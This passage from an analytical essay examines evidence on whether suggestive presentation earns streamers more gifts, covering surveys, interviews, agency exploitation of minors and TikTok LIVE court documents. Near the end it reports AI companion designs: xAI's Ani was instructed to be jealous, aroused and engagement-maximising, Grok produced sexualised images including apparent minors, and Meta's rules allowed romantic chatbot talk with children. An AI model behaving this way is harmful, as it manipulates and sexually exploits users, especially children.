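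The photographs are the bigger limitation for studying suggestive presentation. Chen and her co-authors chose pictures with a natural expression and a conventional pose, which makes the ratings comparable but removes most of the posture and framing that would make a stream suggestive.

Experiments can show more clearly that looks cause a response. *Eye-tracking experiment reveals the influence of streamers' attractiveness on consumer responses* (Dolan, 2024) describes one in which Xiaoli Tang and two colleagues showed 128 students screenshots of people selling lipstick in live streams. They assigned the students at random to more or less attractive sellers. Students who saw the more attractive sellers were more willing to keep watching, take part and buy. They also looked for longer, but this didn't directly lead to a stronger response. The random assignment makes this good evidence about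 the students' answers. However, the students only said whether they would buy a lipstick after seeing a still picture, which is very different from paying a singer to say your name.

Platforms could use a streamer's attractiveness before viewers send any gifts. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,000 face images from a streaming platform to train models that predict attractiveness, and they mention content recommendation as one possible use. The scores would partly reflect beauty filters, which alter facial features and proportions (*Assembling, Breaking, and Refusing the Mask*, 2026). The title of *Being Pretty Does Not Help Your Success*, a study of Chinese women who stream, suggests that some streamers doubt looks help much.

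### Nudity and gifts in the same data

The closest thing to a joint measure of sexual content and income uses data from 2017. In *Adult content in Social Live Streaming Services*, Lykousas, Gómez and Patsakis (2018) studied Live.me and Loops Live, two general streaming apps that banned sexual content. They started from 437 banned accounts with pornographic usernames and collected accounts up to two follower links away. They then ran an image classifier on one frame every three seconds of the available recordings, and labelled a user a producer of adult content if any frame scored above a threshold. They checked 150 of the labelled accounts by eye, and all showed nudity or partial nudity.

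Only Live.me had data on gifts. The researchers labelled 7,135 of 2.9 million users there as producers. These users tended to have more followers, likes and gift income than the rest. Only 21% of them had never received a gift, compared with 65% of ordinary users.

That comparison is unfair, because some ordinary users had probably never broadcast anything. A third of ordinary users had no likes, whereas every producer had at least one. Among ordinary users with at least one like, at least 48% had never received a gift, which is still more than twice the share among producers.

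Hours streamed could explain some of the remaining difference in earnings. People who broadcast often have more chances to receive gifts, and also more chances to be labelled "producers", because a single frame is enough to trigger the label. If each recording had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a user with 100 recordings would have a 63% chance of being labelled. "Producers" would then earn more on average even if nudity had no effect on gifts.

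Live.me had banned fewer than half of its producers, while Loops Live had banned 97%. Relative to the number of users in each sample, producers were about seven times as common on Live.me. This fits the idea that streamers respond to the risk of a ban, although a comparison of two apps with different users can't establish it. Both apps also chose which broadcasts to feature based partly on likes, gifts and messages, which could have widened any difference in income.

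The Live.me data concerns nudity that clearly broke the rules, which may pay very differently from edge-ball content. Surveys cover suggestive presentation more directly, but they rely on self-reports. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing factors of users’ shift to buying expensive virtual gifts*, surveyed 279 Douyu users in Shenzhen who had moved from cheap gifts to ones that cost over 100 yuan (about $14). Of the five factors they tested, "virtual physical intimacy" was most strongly linked to the intention to buy expensive gifts, with a standardised coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.23 for intimate talk. The questions about physical intimacy covered whether the streamer's behaviour felt like being touched, showed off the streamer's body or contained sexual cues.

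Suggestive presentation seems to matter to these viewers, and viewers like them are important to platforms. Cao and her co-authors cite a survey in which 20% of users bought 97% of all gifts. But their own survey covered only people who had already bought expensive gifts, and 94% of the respondents mainly watched women in a section for good-looking streamers. The answers can't show how suggestive presentation affects gifts from other viewers.

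*Factors influencing people's continuous watching intention and consumption intention in live streaming*, a study with 210 respondents in China, found that humour as well as sexual appeal influenced whether people intended to keep watching and to spend money. The size of the influence varied with the type of stream.

### Other explanations for higher earnings

If a study found that suggestive streams earn twice as much per hour as other streams, category alone could explain the gap. As a hypothetical example, chat streams might earn $40 an hour and gaming streams $10, whether or not they are suggestive. Suggestive streams would then earn more on average if a larger share of them were chat streams.

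| | 100 suggestive streams | 100 other streams |
|---|---|---|
| Chat streams, at $40 an hour | 90 | 30 |
| Gaming streams, at $10 an hour | 10 | 70 |
| Average earnings per hour | $37 | $19 |

The suggestive streams may earn almost twice as much only because more of them are chat streams. This is a real possibility, since the prevalence of sexualised streams and the value of gifts both vary greatly by category in the Twitch and Huya figures.

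Total income can mislead in a similar way. The YY streamers in the study of attractiveness broadcast for more than six hours on an average day. Someone who relies on streaming for a living may stay on air longer and be more willing to try whatever brings in gifts. A fair comparison would therefore divide gifts by hours streamed and by number of viewers.

Failed streamers are harder to account for because studies of popular clips or active channels miss most of the people who tried something and gave up. Among 1,923 VTubers, the average monthly income was $2,667, but the median was $127 and a quarter never received a Superchat. Leaving out the people who quit can even reverse a study's result. Suppose 1,000 people try suggestive streaming, and 50 succeed and earn $2,000 a month each while the rest quit with nothing. Another 1,000 try ordinary streaming, and 200 succeed and earn $1,000 each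 while the rest quit with nothing. A researcher who looks only at active streamers will find that suggestive ones earn twice as much. Averaged over everyone who tried, however, suggestive streaming earned $100 a month and ordinary streaming earned $200.

Agencies also make it harder to tell whether suggestive content raises earnings. The top independent VTuber earned an eighth as much as the top agency VTuber. If agencies both promote their streamers and coach them to be more suggestive, earnings that come from the promotion may be wrongly attributed to the coaching. Earnings can also lead to suggestive content. A streamer who happens to attract viewers with money and a taste for suggestive content may become more suggestive because the gifts are already coming in.

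Lin and Jen (2022), in *Internet Celebrity Economy*, analysed ten food streams on Douyu second by second. Even in this innocuous category, the relationship between gifts and both viewers' comments and the streamer's behaviour depended mainly on who was streaming. Lin and Jen warn that studies that ignore differences between streamers, including attractiveness, may reach biased conclusions.

None of these studies isolates the effect of suggestive presentation on gifts or follower growth, so it is unknown whether it benefits streamers on average. It very likely benefits some. The Live.me data, the survey of big spenders and the gifts in the beauty section all suggest this, although each has another possible explanation. The Douyu webcam result and the scarcity of women at the top of Twitch make a large, general reward for women who show themselves on camera seem unlikely. The evidence is consistent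 with either a small gain for most suggestive streamers or a large gain for a few and a loss for the rest.

Researchers could narrow this down by comparing each streamer's more suggestive streams with the same person's other streams in the same category. The Douyu dataset has about 109 streams per person, which should be enough for many of them. Special occasions could still distort the result, because VTubers earn far more than usual at birthday concerts and avatar reveals, and other streamers may well dress up for their own big events. A sudden change in a platform's rules would be a better test, because streamers would have to change how they present themselves on a date they didn't choose.

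## What interviews and studies of app design show about streamers

Streamers don't know whether suggestive streams earn more on average. They decide what to wear and how to behave based on the previous night's gifts, other people's streams, an agency's advice and what the app shows them. They can therefore feel pressure to be suggestive even if most of them wouldn't earn more by doing so.

### What the screens invite people to do

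The "walkthrough method" lets researchers study an app without seeing its code. They use the app as a newcomer would, record each screen, and note what each feature does, how it looks and sounds, and what its name suggests. Ye (2021), in *Streamer-Interface-Viewer Entanglement in Popular Chinese Social Media Apps*, used this method on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Momo, which began as a dating app. Between November 2019 and May 2020, Ye also watched 20 women do "showroom" streaming, which covers singing, dancing and chatting. Most showroom performers are young women, and most viewers are men.

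Momo's live section opened on a grid of edited selfies without names. Viewers saw each streamer's gender and distance from them, could filter by gender and age group, and could open a tab for *yanzhi*, slang for how good-looking a person is. Streamers therefore had to compete on looks before anyone heard them speak. Douyin mixed live streams into its feed of short videos and let people stream only once they had more than 4,000 followers, so newcomers first had to build a following with short videos.

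The two apps' chatrooms were nearly identical. A rose costing one coin appeared as a small symbol, while the most expensive gifts filled the screen with animation and sound for about ten seconds. One singer with over 700,000 followers smiled at comments and ordinary gifts, but clapped or thanked the sender aloud for a valuable one. Many gifts had romantic names, including one on Douyin that means marrying the streamer and taking her home.

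Timed gift contests, which Chinese platforms call "PK", led to suggestive presentation more directly. The losing streamer usually had to perform a forfeit, such as squats with swaying hips or an imitation of riding a horse. Viewers who wanted to see a streamer perform the forfeit could help make her lose by sending gifts to her opponent. The platforms built the contests, but the forfeits seem to be a custom among streamers rather than part of the software.

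Ye concludes that the contests show the platforms' intention to profit from women's bodies. A walkthrough alone can't confirm this, because it shows what a design makes easy, not why a company chose it. On both apps, viewers' comments covered the streamer's body from the shoulders down and left her face clear, which is some evidence that displaying bodies was not the companies' main aim.

### Forbidden in the rules, rewarded in the feed

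Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Ambiguitance*, also walked through Douyin, but looked for contradictions between its rules, ranking system and screens. Their title combines "ambiguity" with "affordance", a design term for an action that a product makes possible. Douyin's rules restrict sexually suggestive content and discourage tipping, but its ranking system favours whatever draws traffic, which in their view rewards edge-ball content. Rankings and viewer counts appear at the top of the screen, while advice to spend within one's means appears only on the page for buying currency, in small, faint type.

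The streamer carries most of the risk. She can earn from edge-ball content as long as it draws viewers, but a viewer who feels cheated can report her. Douyin, which has already taken its share of the gifts, can then punish her under its rules.

Anyone can check the rules and the screens, but the claim about the ranking system is weaker because Zhang and Wang inferred it from a month of watching streams. They began with known showroom streamers and followed Douyin's recommendations of similar accounts, so they would probably have found plenty of edge-ball content even if Douyin rarely showed it to other users. They also call the contradictions "engineered", but a moderation team and a revenue team working separately could produce them without any plan.

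### The gymnast who gained 3.5 million followers in a day

The paper opens with Wu Liufang, a former Chinese gymnastics champion whose Douyin account gained 3.5 million followers in a day after a brief suspension over provocative dance clips. Zhang and Wang mistakenly date this to December 2023. Douyin restored the account on December 1, 2024, according to Global Times' *Douyin penalizes former gymnast Wu Liufang's account, MCN company for misconduct* (2024).

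The figure of 3.5 million comes from Yang, in *Ex-China gymnast Wu Liufang gains 3.5 million fans in a day*. Shine's *Former gymnast sees surge in followers after ban is lifted* puts the gain at nearly 3 million in 24 hours. Together with later figures from Global Times and ifeng's *吴柳芳还清40万外债后首开直播带货* (2026), the Shine report gives this timeline:

| Date | Followers | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
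| Before November 2024 | about 40,000 | About four years of building an audience as a retired gymnast |
| December 1, 2024 | about 2.5 million | An Olympic champion had criticised her in public, and Douyin had restricted her account for a week |
| December 2 | over 5.5 million | Douyin had lifted the restriction |
| December 24, before the penalty | over 6.3 million | Wu had posted nothing new |
| December 24, after the penalty | about 44,000 | Douyin had removed followers it said she gained through misconduct |
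| July 2026 | about 900,000 | Wu had switched to traditional dance |

The Star's *Ex China gymnast suffers second social media ban over sexy dance routines* (2025) reports that Douyin removed 6 million of Wu's followers after deciding that her "line-breaching activities" had attracted them. The timing makes this doubtful for most of those followers. Her account had only seven videos left out of 57 when Douyin restored it, and she did not post or stream in the weeks that followed. The Star also reports that many people supported her out of sympathy for someone working hard to make a living. The clips got Wu noticed, but the quarrel and the ban probably brought in most of her followers. Her record-breaking day is therefore poor evidence that Douyin's ranking system rewards edge-ball content.

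The case is better evidence about who bears the consequences of vulgar content. Douyin blamed Wu's agency, Dahai Xingchen, for manipulating her account to publish vulgar content, and restricted the agency's management of accounts for 30 days. Wu lost 99% of her followers and the ability to earn from the account.

Wu says she gradually chose more provocative content to earn more money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Fall of the 'Princess of the Balance Beam'*. When she started streaming in 2019, her base salary was 3,000 yuan (about $410) a month for six hours a day, and her parents' illnesses had left the family 400,000 yuan in debt. By mid-2026 she had paid off the debt, and her traditional dance videos had attracted far more followers than she had before the scandal, though the scandal had also brought her national attention.

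### How gifts change a performance

*I Love the Feeling of Being on Stage, but I Become Greedy* (Wang, Lee and Fu, 2019) reports interviews with 13 people, 11 of them women, who streamed in Mandarin on platforms where viewers can send gifts. Three received gifts worth at least $5,000 a month. The other ten averaged about $300 in the two months before their interviews.

Gifts had changed what several of the 13 streamers did on camera. Twelve spent most of their streams interacting with viewers. A cellist said that if she just kept playing, viewers would send nothing and leave. A professional dancer took up K-pop routines because her viewers didn't appreciate the styles she normally danced. Another woman, one of the three high earners, received more gifts when she dressed differently, for example in a qipao at Lunar New Year. She complained that many viewers cared about looks and not talent,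 and admitted that she had become greedy for gifts even when her income was very high.

The streamers in this study changed their performances to suit what they thought viewers would pay for. Suggestive presentation could spread in the same way, though the study wasn't about sexual content and dressing up for a festival isn't suggestive in itself.

They often couldn't tell what viewers would pay for. The dancer who took up K-pop sometimes prepared original material and got nothing, then did nothing special and got more than she expected. As a rough illustration, suppose a streamer's nightly gifts have a standard deviation as large as their average, and a more revealing outfit raises them by 25%. She would need about 250 nights in each outfit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. An agency that tracked 50 such streamers would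 need only five nights per streamer in each outfit. A streamer on her own is more likely to guess, copy others or believe what an agency tells her.

Gifts also changed how streamers dealt with viewers. All 13 felt they had to repay people who sent gifts, and one made cards by hand every month for her ten biggest givers. She also offered viewers who had given enough a place in a private chat group, where they could get to know her better. She later closed the group because one member kept sending her disturbing messages. Most of the 13 kept viewers away from their private social media accounts.

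For *Navigating the economy of ambivalent intimacy* (2022), Ye, Dong and Kavka interviewed women who work as showroom streamers. The researchers use the Chinese word *aimei* for the sexually ambiguous closeness that the women try to turn into income. A streamer who is too intimate may break the platform's rules or offend social morals, but one who is too distant fails to give paying viewers the personal attention they want. Ye, Dong and Kavka consider this a deeper form of exploitation because the women themselves have to manage the tension.

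*Stigma, Visibility, and Embodied Labour*, presented at a conference in August 2026, draws on 38 interviews with women who dance on Douyin, Kuaishou and TikTok. The women adjusted their costumes, camera distance, movements and timing to stay visible without getting punished. This fits the prediction that suggestive streams cluster just inside the limit moderators enforce. It also suggests that streamers aim for that limit, although interviews can't show how close they get.

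Small samples like these can reveal what streamers do, but they give poor estimates of how common each practice is. If one streamer in five followed some practice, a random 13 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But a result of 12 out of 13 could turn up by chance even if the true share were only about two-thirds. The 13 weren't chosen at random, either. The researchers found some of them through others and included only people who ran their own streams without an agency. Streamers who had quit long ago, or who were ashamed of what they did on camera, may have been harder to find.

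### Agency targets and coaching

Agencies can explicitly instruct hosts to do what an app only vaguely encourages. *The Beijing News* investigated live-chat apps, where customers send gifts to hosts in group audio rooms and pay for private calls. Sixth Tone's *Honey Trap* is an English version of its report. The two hosts it follows were girls aged 16 and 17, so the case is one of child exploitation as well as evidence about agencies.

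A recruiter told the 16-year-old that she could earn up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a month, but after two weeks she had made less than 50 yuan. Her manager, who worked for an outside agency, expected her to bring in 3,000 yuan in tips each month and threatened to dock her pay by 70% if she didn't. He also coached hosts to flirt. The 17-year-old made 800 yuan in her first month. Her manager told her to chat privately with at least 20 new users a day and handed out scripts for attracting big spenders. In group sessions he praised the top earners and criticised hosts who missed their targets.

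A penalty like this gives a host who is just short of her target a strong reason to do whatever brings in the last few tips. If she keeps 60% of her tips and the agency docks 70% of that for missing a target of 3,000 yuan, tips of 2,900 yuan leave her with 522 yuan, while tips of 3,000 leave her with 1,800.

A recruiter advised a reporter posing as a minor to register with an adult's ID card. One manager defended the use of underage hosts by saying, "No one is forcing them," but that does not justify employing children. The older girl said the work was easier than waiting tables, but she also abandoned her studies, suffered from insomnia and reported abuse to the platforms without result.

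Adult streamers can't always quit either. StratNews Global reports that a streamer in Chongqing was told to pay nearly 154,000 yuan for ending her contract early, and that other contracts set the penalty at ten times a performer's highest monthly pay. It also describes agencies that send gifts to their own streamers to make them look popular, then deduct the cost from the streamers' pay. If this is common, some of the gift income in platform data comes from the agencies themselves.

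These accounts show that some agencies set targets and coach hosts to flirt, but not how most agencies behave, since journalists look for abuses and people in contract disputes have a reason to complain. The low pay is easier to generalise because it matches the measured earnings of streamers on other platforms. Hosts who earn this little find it harder to turn down advice on how to earn more.

### Choice, skill and the label "sexual"

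Many adult streamers describe their work as a choice and take pride in doing it well. In *Selling my soul for views*, published by The World of Chinese, a woman recalls making 2 yuan on her first day of streaming. She watched other streamers daily, bought equipment, and learned about lighting and how to keep a conversation going. Her income rose to 50 or 60 yuan a day, but she worried more about boring her viewers than about money. The dancers in *Stigma, Visibility, and Embodied Labour* defend their work as professional and separate their performances from their morals offline. *Being Pretty Does Not Help Your Success* examines how showroom streamers present themselves as entrepreneurs while critics call them vulgar or hypersexual.

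Men do this work too. *Cashing the pink RMB through docile bodies* (Chen, Whyke and colleagues, 2023) examines male "erotic entrepreneurs" on Douyin and the video site Bilibili, who use sexual innuendo and staged intimacy to attract fans of all genders. They earn from gifts, sponsored products and advertising, and take calculated risks with the rules. The researchers found that erotic performance made the men more visible but also exposed them to exploitation and censorship.

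On this view, a suggestive streamer is a performer who understands her audience, and people who want to protect her from the market may end up taking away her income. Sun (2024) reports in *TMTPost CEO Firmly Supports Former Chinese Gymnast, Defending Equal Right to Live* that the media founder Jany Zhao made a similar argument about Wu. Zhao asked why a retired athlete can't do the same if ordinary people can dress as they like and influencers can dance on camera.

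Another objection is that critics are too quick to call women's streams sexual. For *Playing with the Double Bind* (2022), Cullen analysed forum discussions, watched hundreds of hours of Twitch streams and interviewed 17 women, femme non-binary and genderfluid streamers. Cullen told CaMP Anthropology that the project began with a wish to understand why people discount and police women's earnest efforts in streaming. One way people do this is with the insult "titty streamer", for a woman who supposedly attracts undeserved attention by showing her body.

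Viewers who assume that a woman's streaming success comes from her body will see that success as proof that sex sells, however good she is at games or conversation. The same assumption can affect research. Someone rating clips for sexualisation may score the same vest differently on two women with different figures, and an overall rating won't show why. Reports to moderators can also be biased, since a viewer can report a woman because he dislikes her or wants his money back.

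This is a good reason to distrust complaints as a measure of suggestive content, and to define the term by what a streamer does rather than how her body looks. It doesn't explain forfeits in gift contests or coaching by agencies, where someone does ask for a suggestive performance.

Choice also doesn't rule out pressure. A streamer can be skilled and willing and still be more suggestive than she would be if gifts didn't depend on it. The pressure depends on how much she would lose by refusing. A dancer with another job can give up some gifts to keep her own style, but this is much harder for someone with a monthly target, a penalty for leaving or 400,000 yuan of family debt.

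## What lawsuits, internal documents and insiders reveal

A platform's staff can check what its ranking system rewards, while streamers have to guess. Some of what TikTok's staff wrote on the subject became public in January 2025, after a judge ordered the release of most of the redacted passages in Utah's lawsuit over TikTok LIVE. Leaks, court filings and former employees have revealed some similar information about companies that make AI companions.

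### TikTok's inquiry into LIVE

In April 2022, Forbes reported that viewers were paying teenagers for sexual behaviour on TikTok LIVE. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection, TikTok responded with an internal inquiry called "Project Meramec" and presented the results to staff that May. The inquiry found that 112,000 users aged 13 to 15 had hosted live sessions in January 2022, although the minimum age for hosts was 16. Adults had sent these users a significant number of direct messages. The ages came from TikTok's own system for sorting users, so the company had some indication that these hosts were too young.

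The inquiry also covered "transactional gifting", in which a host does something in return for a gift. Utah's lawyers quote a reference to "significant revenue" from it and put the number of gifts at one million in January 2022. At TikTok's prices, a million gifts could be worth anything from $10,000 to $300 million. The lawyers also say that much of this revenue came from sexual content, but they give no figure.

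TikTok employees also wrote that the company had "created an environment that encourages sexual content". They explained that LIVE's recommendation algorithm "prefers feeds with gifts" and so "incentivizes sexual content". In another internal passage, staff wrote that transactional sexual content met most of the business's measures of success and was "pushed to TopLives", apparently a selection of promoted streams.

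This is the most direct evidence that the ranking loop exists on a real platform. Zhang and Wang inferred what Douyin's algorithm favours from a month of watching streams, whereas TikTok's employees were in a position to know how their own algorithm worked. The employees' second step, from gifts to sexual content, is less certain because it holds only if sexual streams attract more gifts than other streams, and the public passages contain no such comparison. The remark about measures of success suggests that somebody at TikTok had looked at the numbers, but a sexual stream could do well on most measures without doing better than a popular singer's stream.

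### Quotations and conclusions

Utah's lawyers often put an employee's words and their own conclusion in the same sentence. Some of the quoted words can also be read more mildly.

| What TikTok's documents contain | What Utah's lawyers conclude | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm "prefers feeds with gifts" and "incentivizes sexual content" | TikTok knows that viewers are likelier to send gifts for sexualised acts | Staff saw a risk in the design but hadn't measured it |
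| A 2021 plan to raise LIVE revenue to "$750K/day" and reduce "ban rates" | Executives put revenue before safety | TikTok wanted fewer mistaken bans, or hosts who knew the rules better |
| A May 2022 review of how "valuable" underage hosts were | TikTok wanted to know what they were worth before it would protect them | Staff were estimating the effect of a rule change, as they would for any other |

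The review in the last row concerned hosts aged 16 and 17, who were allowed to stream at the time. It found 384,833 of them, who had streamed for over seven million minutes, or about 18 minutes each, according to the unsealed passages listed by the Utah Division of Consumer Protection. The lawyers don't give the period, but if it was a month, most of these hosts streamed very little and TikTok had little to lose by excluding them. TikTok raised the minimum age to 18 about six months later.

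In a staff chat from February 2022, one TikTok employee called it "irresponsible" to expect people to use LIVE wisely. Another doubted that the company would accept more limits, because LIVE was "such a huge part of the strategy". Utah's lawyers call this an admission that TikTok put profits above safety. In the next message, an employee argued that TikTok couldn't restrict access so much that LIVE stopped growing, but should restrict it where harm was more likely. The reply was that certain colleagues, whose names are redacted, didn't "seem keen". The full exchange still reflects badly on TikTok, but it shows employees who wanted stricter limits and expected resistance, rather than a company decision.

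The lawyers also use a larger figure for underage hosts in their introduction, where they say the inquiry found "hundreds of thousands" of children aged 13 to 15 hosting streams. Their detailed allegations give only the figure of 112,000 for January. Both could be true if different children hosted in other months, but the lawyers give a date and a source only for the smaller number.

A TikTok spokesperson told Utah News Dispatch that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and outdated documents" and ignores safety measures such as screen-time limits for teenagers and tools for parents. The statement disputes the documents' context but not their authenticity. TikTok had earlier tried to keep the passages secret, arguing that they were confidential business records or trade secrets.

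The complaint about cherry-picking is partly fair. One footnote cites a document numbered 78,784, so TikTok probably handed over at least that many pages, and the lawyers quote a few dozen passages. That many pages from any large company will contain something damning. This is a good reason to be careful with remarks about the company's priorities, but it matters less for a count of underage hosts or a description of how the algorithm works.

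Some of the allegations are also hard to attribute to missing context. A 2020 programme protected TikTok's most valuable accounts through "delayed enforcement" and spared the top tier from permanent bans. TikTok knew that most "elite" accounts appeared to break its rules on sexually explicit content, and about 1,400 elite creators were minors. If streamers stop just short of the point where moderators act, as the theory predicts, the programme would have let the creators whom others were most likely to copy go further.

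In 2022 TikTok also dropped its policy against "giftbaiting", in which hosts ask for gifts in exchange for promises. TikTok's definition included sexual behaviour, although its separate rules on nudity presumably still applied. In a 2023 survey, American users reported what TikTok calls "adult nudity and sexual activity" in 13.7% of LIVE streams. That figure may be too high if some respondents counted suggestive dancing.

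Raising the minimum age for hosts doesn't help if the platform can't tell how old they are. In June 2022 TikTok acknowledged internally that it lacked the means to verify identity and so couldn't systematically keep minors from hosting or sending gifts. In April 2023, after the new rule, CNN set up an account for a fictional 14-year-old, and within 17 minutes the app was recommending sexually suggestive live streams. The rule about hosts didn't stop the app from recommending such streams to a young viewer's account, though one account can't show how common this was.

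People outside the Utah case have made related accusations. We Got This Covered reports that a former moderator told the BBC it was "not in TikTok's interest to clamp down" on the soliciting of sex, and that TikTok said it had "zero tolerance for exploitation". The moderator described an incentive, which an outsider could infer from the price list, rather than a decision he or she had witnessed. The BBC estimates that TikTok keeps up to 70% of a gift, while Utah puts the share at 50%. The two figures roughly agree if the BBC included app-store fees.

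Kentucky's lawyers allege that TikTok prioritised "beautiful people" in its short-video app, according to AP's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. TikTok again said the complaint took outdated documents out of context. Even if true, the allegation would show that TikTok favoured good looks, not suggestive behaviour.

### Where the TikTok cases stand

Utah has two separate cases against TikTok. One claims that TikTok knowingly designed its app to be addictive, and MLex's *TikTok gets June 2027 trial date on Utah addictive design claims* (2026) reports a trial date of June 7, 2027. The other, filed in June 2024, concerns LIVE. The Utah Attorney General's Office's *Utah court denies TikTok's motion to dismiss in landmark children's protection lawsuit* is about the addictive-design case, but it says the state planned to advance the LIVE complaint as well. There appears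 to have been no verdict or settlement in the LIVE case by early December 2026, so no court has yet tested Utah's reading of the documents.

Minnesota is also challenging LIVE's payment system. In March 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the state's lawsuit, which alleges that TikTok combined live streaming with unlicensed virtual currencies, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). The ruling allows the claims to proceed but does not decide whether they are true.

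Cases about other parts of TikTok have gone further. Law360's *Texas Judge Finds TikTok Let Minors See Harmful Content* reports a ruling that the company misled consumers about its content moderation. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) describes a deal reached just before trial that includes stronger age checks, a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and an optional feed without personalised recommendations. Alabama's lawsuit was about addictive features, so the settlement doesn't establish whether gifts reward sexual content.

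### "User active seconds" and the launch of Ani

TikTok's staff described what live-stream hosts did and what the algorithm then promoted. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, employees themselves wrote the role that the AI companion plays.

The main account is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They spoke to more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, Musk's social network, and obtained internal documents. After Musk left his government role in May 2025, he pressed staff to make xAI's chatbot, Grok, more popular. In meeting after meeting, he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok.

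xAI changed its approach to sexual material at about the same time. It had told several teams to skip such material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that policy had changed, and one employee said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Staff who helped shape Grok's answers had to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would work with sexual and disturbing content, and recruiters had to ask applicants whether they were comfortable with explicit material.

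Ani, an anime-style companion with game-like features, came out within weeks of Musk's return. The Post found her instructions in the source code of Grok's website. She was to expect the user's "undivided adoration", be "extremely jealous" and always be somewhat aroused. Other companions were instructed to leave users "wanting more" and to offer a question or story when a conversation stalled.

The evidence for these claims varies in quality. Two people described the "user active seconds" measure, but former employees may have grievances or have seen only part of what went on. The waiver is better supported, because two people confirmed receiving it and the Post has a copy. The instructions show, without relying on anyone's memory or motives, that xAI wanted Ani to be sexual and possessive from the start, even with users who hadn't asked for either.

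The instructions don't show why xAI wanted this. Consumer software companies commonly measure time spent, and "user active seconds" would count time with a good maths tutor the same as time with a chatbot playing a jealous girlfriend. Longer chats also cost the company money under a flat subscription. But a company trying to catch up with ChatGPT may value growth more than this year's profit. David Evan Harris, who formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies are trying to show that their user bases are growing and that they have something people will pay for. That would explain why xAI tried to increase the time users spent even though its pricing didn't directly reward it.

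Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. Readers therefore don't have the company's explanation for changing its rules, but the lack of a response doesn't confirm the Post's account.

The investigation also covers a scandal over sexualised AI images, which differs from the companion issue because it involved real people who hadn't consented. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but xAI still built its image-editing tools into X in December 2025. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok refuses to make anything illegal.

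On December 1, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that New Mexico had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. A trial may make public the full warnings and any written replies from managers.

### Did sexual content pay for Grok?

Siddiqui and colleagues write that Musk's push worked in at least one way. Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19, 2026, than in the same part of December. But Ani had been available since the previous July, so it is unlikely to have caused the January jump. The image scandal was in the news all month, and some people probably downloaded Grok out of curiosity. Others may have wanted to make such images themselves.

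The jump also didn't last. The Next Web's *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story* (2026) reports that downloads fell from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. The article also cites Reuters for a second-quarter survey of American consumers and workers, in which fewer than two people in a thousand paid for Grok.

Later claims about how much Grok depends on sexual content draw on two separate sources, one of which concerns usage. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) says that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic, a figure it takes from another report. The share of traffic can differ from the share of users. If one user in ten each sent fifteen times as many requests as each of the other users, that tenth would account for over 60% of traffic.

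The other source concerns revenue. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, had to publish a prospectus when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) is an amended version of that prospectus, and WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports the main figures. Revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X together grew by $365 million in 2025 and by another $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. On March 31, Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers and X had 4.4 million.

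A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so these numbers deserve more trust than an anonymous tip. They allow a rough estimate of how much money sexual content could bring in, although they don't separate it from anything else. Grok subscriptions start at $10 a month in the United States. If all 1.9 million subscribers paid that, they would bring in about $228 million a year. Even if every one of them had signed up for sexual content, it would have provided about 7% of the AI division's $3.2 billion revenue in 2025. This estimate leaves out the higher prices some subscribers pay and any X subscriptions that sexual content helps sell.

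SpaceX listed Grok's "Spicy" mode, which allows sexual material, among the risks to its business. This shows that the expected cost of trouble, the *L* in the profit equation, had become large enough for the lawyers to mention. It isn't an admission of wrongdoing, because companies list many risks to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

During the scandal, Grok restricted image generation to paying accounts. Critics called this a way to make money from abuse. Payment details also make abusers easier to trace, so the restriction could have served either purpose or both.

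### Meta's written rules

In August 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz published extracts from *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child but ruled out describing sexual acts to a child in role-play. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

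Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romantic chat with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. It's odd to call the examples inconsistent with policy when several departments had approved them, though few senior people may have read every example in such a long document.

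The rules show what Meta was prepared to let its chatbots do, but not how often they did it. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that its testers could draw Meta's chatbots into sexual role-play from accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and said sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days. That would be 200 in every million, which is rare for a typical user but a large number across a service of Meta's size.

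A separate lawsuit by New Mexico made more internal messages public in January 2026. Reuters reported that Meta's child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic chatbots that posed as minors. An employee wrote in a summary of a later meeting that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. Stone replied that the same documents showed Zuckerberg asking for explicit chatbots to be kept from younger users. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a ban on explicit talk can still allow a lot of romantic talk. Romantic talk that stays within such a ban resembles edge-ball content in live streaming, except that here the company sets the limit.

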